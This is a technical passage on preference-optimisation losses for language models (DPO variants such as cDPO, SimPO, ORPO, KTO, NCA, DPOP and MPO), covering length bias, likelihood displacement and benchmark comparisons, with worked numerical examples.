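The first term is zero once y_w leads by δ. Until then it pushes with constant strength, so badly misordered pairs get no extra weight. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on a good response y*, which is either a response from the fine-tuning data or the top-ranked sample from the fine-tuned model. This term replaces the reference model, which the loss doesn't use.

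Wrong labels call for another change. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped. Conservative DPO (cDPO) then uses label smoothing, which gives each pair a small share of the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Differentiating with respect to Δ shows that the weight on a pair changes from σ(−Δ) to σ(−Δ) − ε. The weight reaches zero when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε and is negative for larger Δ, so the margin has a finite target here too. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every labeller independently misses the "right" answer equally often, that agreement implies an ε of about 0.16 and a target margin of about 1.6. But because ε is the same for the whole dataset, a pair with an obvious answer gets the same target margin as one where the labellers'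 choices are effectively random.

### Losses without a reference model

The reference model costs memory, or at least an extra pass over the data before training. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), originally a method for machine translation, drops it and compares the policy's own log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

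The preference term is DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The λ term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. *SynPO* (2025), a paper on video captioning, lists λ and β as the two settings to tune.

The reference model limits how far the policy moves, and it also corrects for length. If a preferred response has 100 tokens, a rejected one has 50, and each token has a log-probability of −1, then CPO's gap starts at −50. At β = 0.1 the pair gets a weight of 0.993, as if the model had ranked it badly wrong, even though the responses differ only in length. In DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities contain the same difference, so subtracting them cancels it.

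Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) solves this by averaging over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

In the example both averages are −1 and the gap is 0. With a target margin γ > 0, the loss on a pair falls below log 2 only when the average log-probability of y_w exceeds that of y_l by more than γ/β. Averaging also has the practical advantage that the score SimPO trains, unlike DPO's implicit reward, is close to the one that determines which tokens the model writes.

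SimPO drops the term that ties the policy to its starting point. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), training SimPO to convergence is "never feasible", and early stopping is needed to avoid overfitting. That paper proposes a rival loss, but its point follows from SimPO's formula. With one label per pair and no reference model, nothing in the loss limits how far the policy moves, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit it instead.

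Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes further and removes the separate fine-tuning stage as well. Let p(y) = e^(ℓ(y)), which is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Its odds are p(y)/(1 − p(y)), and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log p(y_w)+\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

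The first term trains the model to write responses like y_w, and the second trains it to favour them over y_l. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes the result as a single-stage method without a reference model. The odds differ noticeably from the probability only because p is an average over tokens. A whole response might have a probability of e^(−40), which would make 1 − p practically 1 and the odds practically equal to the probability. When p is around 0.1 to 0.9, the two differ, and the odds rise more steeply as p approaches 1.

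Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that ORPO worked better when fine-tuning and preference training were separate stages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model both ways and measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and the result is corrected for answer length. The original one-stage version won 14.8% of comparisons. Fine-tuning first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Adding the fine-tuning term back in the second stage lowered the score to 13.4%. Their explanation is that the odds-ratio term, when expanded, already contains −log p(y_w), so the extra copy is redundant.

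They also found that a reference model helps when fine-tuning data is scarce. With 1% to 5% of the full set, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than most of the other losses. With 10%, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score.

### Length bias

Raters of all kinds tend to prefer long answers, which is why AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. As a result, the longer response often wins in most pairs of a preference dataset. DPO can make this bias worse because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 4 for a 400-token response and by 2 for a 200-token response. A policy can then widen the margin on many pairs by making the general style of long answers slightly more likely, without learning what made those answers better.

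SimPO's averaging removes the advantage of having more tokens to add up. Another correction keeps the reference model and puts a price α on each token in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The derivation of DPO goes through as before with r − α|y| in place of r. Solving for the reward now leaves an extra α|y|, so the loss becomes

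$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

With α = 0.01 and two responses of 300 and 200 tokens, the pair starts training with a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the longer response won. If the shorter one won, the weight starts at 0.73. The loss thus discounts the part of a long response's win that it attributes to length, and gives more weight to pairs whose outcome length can't explain. Some long answers win because they contain more of what the user asked for, and the penalty applies to those too.

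### One pair under three losses

These losses can rank the same pair of responses differently. In the earlier DPO example, the policy's log-probabilities were −40 for y_w and −45 for y_l, against −42 and −44 under the reference model, so h = 3. Because h is positive, DPO and IPO rank the pair correctly. But if y_w has 20 tokens and y_l has 30, the policy's average log-probabilities per token are −2.0 and −1.5, so SimPO ranks y_l above y_w.

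The table gives the loss and the push on each response's log-probability, which is the negative of the loss's derivative. A positive push raises the log-probability. The lower half gives the same quantities after more training has moved the policy's log-probabilities to −38 and −46, which makes h = 6.

| | DPO (β = 0.1) | IPO (β = 0.1) | SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h = 3:** loss | 0.554 | 4.0 | 2.127 |
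| push on y_w | +0.043 | +4.0 | +0.088 |
| push on y_l | −0.043 | −4.0 | −0.059 |
| **h = 6:** loss | 0.437 | 1.0 | 1.896 |
| push on y_w | +0.035 | −2.0 | +0.085 |
| push on y_l | −0.035 | +2.0 | −0.057 |

DPO keeps pushing in the same direction, but slightly less. IPO reverses direction because it has passed its target of 5. SimPO pushes almost as hard as before because the preferred response still has the lower average log-probability. It also pushes harder on the shorter response, since it divides each push by the response's length. The hinge loss of SLiC with δ = 1 would be zero for this pair at both stages, because y_w already leads by 5 and then by 8 in total log-probability.

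IPO's numbers are much larger than the others, mostly because of its units. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients by their recent size, so multiplying a whole loss by 100 makes little difference. The relative sizes of the gradients from different pairs matter more.

### Labels on single responses and scores on many

A thumbs-up button produces a prompt, one response and a verdict. DPO can't use this because there is no second response. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as judging outcomes by their distance from a reference point and feeling losses more than gains. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward. The loss on one example is

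$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{if the response is good}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(z_0-\hat r(x,y))\big)&\text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point z_0 is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A developer can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for an imbalanced dataset, such as one with ten times as many good responses as bad ones, or to penalise one kind of mistake more heavily.

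KTO has only one response, so the β log Z(x) term that separates its implicit and true rewards can't cancel as it does in DPO. Subtracting z_0 can remove it instead. By the equation that links the two rewards, the average true reward of the policy's own responses to x is β KL + β log Z(x), so subtracting that average from the true reward cancels the term. The cancellation is exact only with the KL divergence for that particular prompt. In practice KTO uses one estimate for a whole batch, calculated by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, so some of the difference between prompts remains.

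KTO also weights difficult examples differently from DPO. An example's weight is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), where u is how far the implicit reward lies on the right side of z_0. This is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.045 at both u = 3 and u = −3. An example that the policy gets badly wrong has little influence, whereas DPO gives a pair that far out of order nearly its full weight. KTO's weighting limits the damage from mislabelled examples, but it also means the policy learns little from correctly labelled examples of prompts it handles badly.

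Other datasets have more information than pairs can hold. An AI judge may score four responses to one prompt at 9, 8, 8 and 3, and a developer who wants pairs typically keeps the best one and one of the others. InfoNCA, an adaptation of the InfoNCE loss used for image and text embeddings, trains on all of them. It first turns the scores s_1, …, s_K into target probabilities q_i with a temperature α, then asks the implicit rewards to reproduce those targets:

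$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}$$

At α = 1 the targets for the four responses are 0.575, 0.212, 0.212 and 0.001. The two second-best responses still get substantial credit, whereas a pairwise loss might have used one of them as the rejected example. With two responses and a target of 1 for the better one, the formula reduces to DPO. The drawback of using the scores is that the targets depend on their exact values, so a judge who rarely gives less than 7 produces different targets from one who uses the whole scale.

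Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses the same targets but scores each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)\big)+\frac{1}{K}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

For an ordinary pair, the NCA loss is lowest when the implicit reward of y_w is log 2, or 0.69, and that of y_l is as low as possible. If both rewards have dropped to −1, NCA pushes y_w up with a strength of 0.60 and y_l down with a strength of 0.13. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it would not change if both fell by the same amount. NCA is therefore similar to the anchor terms that keep a preferred response from becoming less likely.

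### What a logical reading adds

The form f(ρ, β) makes it easy to produce another variant by changing ρ, but it doesn't say what a given ρ means. Richardson and colleagues treat "the model considers this response valid" as a proposition that is true with the probability the model gives the response. Two responses then have four possible combinations. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.6 for y_w and 0.3 for y_l:

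| y_w valid | y_l valid | Probability | CPO counts it for | ORPO counts it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.18 | both | neither |
| yes | no | 0.42 | y_w | y_w |
| no | yes | 0.12 | y_l | y_l |
| no | no | 0.28 | neither | neither |

CPO and ORPO both rest on the rule that if the rejected response is valid, the preferred one must be valid too. They differ only in the cases they count. Both leave out the case where neither response is valid, and ORPO also leaves out the case where both are. Suppose the probability is 0.18 that both responses are valid, 0.42 that only the preferred one is, and 0.12 that only the rejected one is. CPO's ratio is then (0.18 + 0.42)/(0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6/0.3 = 2, while ORPO's is 0.42/0.12 = 3.5, which is the ratio of the odds.

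The method also relates losses from different papers. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability gap from CPO's ρ gives exactly DPO's ρ. Doing the same to ORPO gives a loss that Richardson and colleagues describe as new. SimPO has the same logical structure as DPO, with γ serving as a made-up reference model. IPO has the same rule as DPO, and SLiC the same rule as CPO, because f doesn't affect the logic. DPO's rule is a somewhat awkward one about four propositions, and Richardson and colleagues admit that the cases it leaves out are "hard to justify from first principles".

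They calculate that four model predictions allow about 4.3 billion such losses, although many of these would be pointless. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on each of four new losses related to CPO. The best won 52.0% of comparisons with CPO, and the other three won between 46.0% and 48.9%. One of those three won 57.9% on one group of prompts and 34.7% on another. The logic is good for showing which losses have the same meaning, but not for predicting which will train well, because by design it leaves out f, β and length averaging.

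### Whether the choice of loss matters

Papers that introduce a variant generally report that it beats DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, points out that each paper uses its own base models, data and benchmarks, so nobody can compare the gains. Some of the gains have nonetheless become widely accepted. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, ask in their survey why SimPO outperforms DPO without asking whether it does.

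Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the best available test. They trained the same fine-tuned model with each of eight losses on the same 61,000 pairs, generally searching over at least six values of β and several learning rates per loss. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on ArenaHard, another benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with a baseline's. Before preference training, the fine-tuned model had a win rate of 2.6%. APO-Zero and Cal-DPO are DPO variants that control each response's implicit reward individually, and ASFT is a version of ORPO that scores the two responses separately.

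| Loss | Scores responses | Best β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | as a pair | 1.0 | 21.5% |
| ORPO (second stage only) | as a pair | 0.5 | 20.9% |
| IPO | as a pair | 0.001 | 19.1% |
| DPO | as a pair | 0.003 | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | separately | 0.003 | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | separately | 0.0003 | 15.2% |
| NCA | separately | 0.0003 | 15.1% |
| ASFT | separately | 0.1 | 13.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to two points. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that no loss does better than DPO after tuning. That is slightly generous to DPO, since SimPO is 2.5 points ahead in the table, but the intervals overlap, and with a 3-billion-parameter model the differences were too small to separate the methods. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, all eight losses won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons.

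Tuning had a far larger effect than the choice of loss. The original ASFT has no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on the summaries by 43.4 points, about eight times the gap between the best and worst tuned losses on that task. DPO's best β ranged from 0.05 for summaries to 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The usual default is 0.1, so comparing a carefully tuned variant with DPO at its default may measure little more than the effect of tuning.

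The best values of β also suggest why DPO and IPO perform about equally well. At β = 0.003, DPO's weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.4 when the gap h reaches 135. At β = 0.001, IPO's target is 500, and at a gap of 135 its push is 27% weaker than at the start. Both loss curves are nearly straight up to that point. IPO's target and the infinite margin it was designed to prevent are both still far off, so the two losses produce similar updates.

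The clearest pattern is that all four pairwise losses beat all four losses that score responses separately, both at 8 billion parameters and with Mistral 7B, a model from another family. A random ranking would put the four pairwise losses on top 1 time in 70, since there are 70 ways to choose four losses from eight. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate scoring wastes some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. They expect this to matter only for tasks of moderate difficulty, because an easy task leaves capacity to spare and a hard one leaves too little for the shift to happen at all. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing them. They also didn't test KTO, and the comparison is a little unfair to NCA, because they tested it on pairs although it can use sets of scored responses.

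Li included KTO in a broader but rougher comparison of DPO with 19 variants, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. The data aren't precise enough to support this estimate. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and still missed the strict significance threshold that testing 19 variants requires, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain. A bug in how the software shuffled the data also gave 12 of the 20 methods identical training losses in all five repeats, which were supposed to vary randomly.

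SimPO's defeat may be due more to its settings than to the method itself. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. The ratio γ/β sets the target lead in average log-probability, here 5, which means tokens in the preferred response must be on average 148 times as likely as those in the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept γ/β at 0.5, a factor of only 1.6, and found that SimPO worked best with β between 0.5 and 2. Yet with Li's settings, SimPO scored highest on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9% and KTO's 80.2%. Li attributes much of that reversal to how reliably each model wrote its answer in the format the benchmark requires. On a harder maths benchmark, five training methods finished within 0.54 points of each other, compared with a spread of 19.3 points on GSM8K.

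## Falling likelihoods and the terms added to prevent them

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. In the earlier worked example, log-ratios of 2 for y_w and −1 for y_l gave a loss of 0.554 at β = 0.1. Log-ratios of −2 and −10 give a lower loss, 0.371, even though training has made the preferred response about 7.4 times less likely. The loss is lower because the rejected response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

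Probabilities add to 1, so other responses gain whatever y_w and y_l lose, and the DPO loss has no term for those other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives 0.5 to the preferred response y_w, 0.3 to the rejected response y_l and 0.2 to a third. A policy with probabilities 0.75, 0.075 and 0.175 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, because y_w is ten times as likely as y_l under both. But the second policy produces the third response 89% of the time, even though no labeller judged that response.

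### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the name likelihood displacement for training in which the loss falls and the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too. Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these in the simplest possible setting. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and used responses of one token each. The preferred token still lost between 0.21 and 0.96 of probability. Some of their results, each averaged over ten prompts and taken at the lowest point in training, were:

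| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also Yes |

Similar falls occurred without any prior fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

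Their explanation is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector h. It also has a vector W(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and the token's score is the inner product of W(y) and h. To raise the score of the preferred token y_w relative to that of the dispreferred token y_l, a gradient step moves h in the direction W(y_w) − W(y_l). This also changes the scores of other tokens, each by an amount that depends on how closely its vector aligns with that direction.

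For example, suppose the vectors have one dimension, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. The direction from Never to No is positive, so it points towards Yes. If No, Yes and Never start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, moving h by 1 changes them to 0.53, 0.46 and 0.01. The loss has improved because No is now 46 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but Yes has also become far more likely.

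For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity between y_w and y_l, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of y_w, and H_l the same for y_l. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model's representations of the two responses are more alike, and it predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of y_w. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, which is a big simplification, but the prediction did well in tests. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score, preferred responses lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores and gained likelihood in the group with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier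 work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the falls. Pairs in which the rejected response is longer tend to have high CHES scores.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour a developer is training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

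After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training on a pair of refusals lowered the likelihood of both, and some of that probability moved to compliant responses. The data contained no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain the drop.

Their remedy is to filter the data. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. However, the filter has to discard most of the data. It worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that similar pairs may still contain useful information,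 even if a margin-based loss extracts it poorly. For instance, a pair of refusals can show which one is more polite.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way for y_w to lose probability, which comes from pushing y_l down. A model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token changes the scores by

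$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-\pi_l)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\ \text{ for every other token } v$$

Each of the other scores rises in proportion to the token's own probability, so the most likely token gains the most. With η = 1 and four tokens, the result is:

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
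| Next | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| Next | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The two middle tokens lose nearly half their probability even though their scores went up. The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01, so most of the leading token's gain comes from the middle two. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces the effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write. It argues that DPO's weight doesn't shrink enough on such pairs.

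DPO also pushes the likelihood of y_w up, which partly protects it from falling. If the two responses differ in one token after identical text, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every other token's score, so only the preferred token's score rises and only the rejected token's score falls. After the responses diverge, the two pushes act on different distributions and no longer cancel in this way.

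To find where the probability went in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of y_w and y_l. All of these became less likely during DPO. They then took the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of y_w, and found that the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. A model whose most probable tokens keep gaining probability is prone to repeating itself, a common symptom of too much DPO. Most developers train for far fewer than eight epochs, so the effect is smaller in ordinary training.

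The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected response, y_l, more likely, so lowering its probability later does less damage to the probabilities of other responses. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained the usual way, with either ChatGPT or Claude as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

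Ren and Sutherland's analysis favours training on responses sampled from the model itself, since these tend to be more probable under it. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs came from the models being trained, but the preferred responses still lost likelihood. Sampling from the policy can reduce squeezing without making the two responses in a pair less alike.

### When a fall is harmless

A fall in the likelihood of y_w matters only if the probability moves to worse responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes". They suspect this is common in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well despite falling likelihoods. A long response has a tiny probability to begin with, and a good paraphrase serves the user just as well.

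Even perfect training can lower the probability of a preferred response. In the earlier example with three responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy at β = 0.5 reduces the probability of response B from 0.30 to 0.16, even though B would be preferred in any pair with A. By the equation for the best policy, a response should become less likely whenever its reward is below β log Z(x), regardless of the response it was paired with. The log-probability of y_w is therefore a useful warning sign but not a measure of quality, so developers also need to read, or at least score, what the model now writes instead.

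### Terms that hold the preferred response up

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever y_w is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\lambda\max\Big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

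When the log-ratio of y_w is positive, this loss is the same as DPO. When it is negative, the loss pushes y_w up 1 + λ times as hard as it pushes y_l down. Because the penalty is inside σ, a large enough fall in the log-ratio of y_l can still offset a fall in that of y_w, but with λ = 5 the log-ratio of y_l has to drop by more than 6 for each unit that the log-ratio of y_w falls below zero.

A simpler option is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on y_w, usually averaged over tokens:

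$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

SLiC and CPO have included such a term from the start. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used one with a coefficient of 0.2 for Llama 3 to preserve formatting and keep preferred responses from losing likelihood. Meta also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both responses, so the loss was raising and lowering their likelihood at once, which had led the model to repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, used a coefficient of 1, according to *Atla Selene Mini* (2025).

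The likelihood term's gradient is smaller than DPO's at first but stays constant during training. For a 100-token response with α = 1, its gradient with respect to log π_θ(y_w|x) has magnitude 0.01, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training with β = 0.1. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, falling below 0.01 at a margin of about 2.2. The likelihood term keeps raising the likelihood of y_w even after it has recovered, which is undesirable if y_w is merely the better of two mediocre responses. An added fine-tuning term can do harm, as it did with ORPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests.

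Work on images often uses an anchor term, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, add to the loss for vision-language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\delta\Big)$$

The anchor term compares the implicit reward of y_w with a fixed target δ, which is 0 by default. The push on y_w weakens once its implicit reward passes the target, so the anchor limits imitation, unlike the likelihood term. As in KTO, the β log Z term doesn't cancel, so setting the anchor at zero assumes that every preferred response is good enough that it should become more probable, not just better than its rival. On its own, the anchor term improved only slightly on DPO in the paper's tests.

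The two policies from the start of this section show how much each term changes. Suppose that y_w has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −42 under the reference model, and let β = 0.1:

| Loss | Log-ratios 2 and −1 | Log-ratios −2 and −10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.554 | 0.371 |
| DPOP (λ = 5) | 0.554 | 0.798 |
| DPO + likelihood term (α = 1) | 2.554 | 2.571 |
| DPO + anchor (δ = 0) | 1.152 | 1.169 |

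DPO favours the policy in which y_w has become less likely, and all the others favour the one in which it has become more likely. The likelihood term and the anchor reverse DPO's order only narrowly, and at α = 0.2 the likelihood term would not reverse it. These terms discourage a fall in the likelihood of y_w but can't rule it out, which may be why new remedies keep appearing. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries changing the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model, and *ACPO* (2026) tries asymmetric constraints for vision-language models. Video models may need such remedies most, since repetitive frames make displacement worse, according to *LeanPO* (2025).

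### Mixed Preference Optimization

Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) combines DPO with a likelihood term and a loss that scores each response separately. Wang, Chen and colleagues developed it in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) to improve visual reasoning rather than to reduce hallucination. They had found that many open vision-language models did worse when they reasoned step by step. On MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images, the open 8-billion-parameter model InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% when it answered directly and 56.8% when it reasoned first. They attribute this to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model continues only correct text and never its own mistakes.

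Plain DPO on a large dataset raised accuracy but damaged the text. In one example, the DPO-trained model compared two swimming times, settled on an answer, and then wrote a series of empty numbered steps until it ran out of space. Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses were falling together, and designed MPO to stop this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}}+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

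with w_p = 0.8, w_q = 0.2, w_g = 1 and β = 0.1. The DPO loss teaches the relative preference. The generation loss is the token-averaged likelihood term on y_w, with a coefficient of 1. The remaining part is a binary classifier loss, BCO, which is meant to teach absolute quality. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(-(\hat r(y_l)-\delta)\big)$$

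The half of the loss for y_w has the same form as the anchor term, but here δ is a moving average of earlier implicit rewards. If the implicit rewards of all responses drift down together, δ falls with them and the loss hardly changes. In MPO, only the generation loss acts directly on the absolute likelihood of y_w.

Wang and colleagues built about 3 million pairs without human labellers. The InternVL2 models wrote up to 32 solutions to each question with a known answer. Correct solutions became preferred responses, and those with a wrong or missing final answer became rejected ones, which gave 2.5 million of the pairs. In these pairs, rejected responses average 350 tokens and preferred ones 300. By Razin and colleagues' measure, a longer rejected response makes displacement more likely.

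The other 750,000 pairs come from questions with no single right answer. The preferred response is the model's answer when it can see the image. To create the rejected response, Wang and colleagues cut this answer in half and had the model finish it without the image, which tends to produce more hallucinations. The first half is identical in both responses, so it cancels out of the DPO margin and only the other losses train it. They also used this method to generate rejected responses for an existing dataset. Training on the resulting pairs cut the share of responses with hallucinated objects on Object HalBench from 18.4% to 7.6%. The dataset's original method, which checks each claim separately, achieved 7.3% but used far more computation. Cutting after a quarter or three quarters of the response gave worse results (9.3% and 11.6%).

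**The ablations.** Wang and colleagues compared combinations of losses on M3CoT, a benchmark of science, maths and common-sense questions with images, using pairs made from its own training questions:

| Training of InternVL2-8B | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| BCO | 78.1% | 78.4% |
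| DPO + BCO | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| DPO + generation loss | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| MPO (all three) | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Reasoning step by step hurts the model trained with DPO alone and helps once the generation loss is added. Adding the generation loss to DPO also reduces the share of responses with no readable answer from 16.4% to 0.4%, close to MPO's 0.3%. Part of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from unfinished answers rather than bad reasoning. With w_g reduced to 0.01, step-by-step answers were again worse than direct ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generation loss is the key component, but BCO on its own does almost as well in the table.

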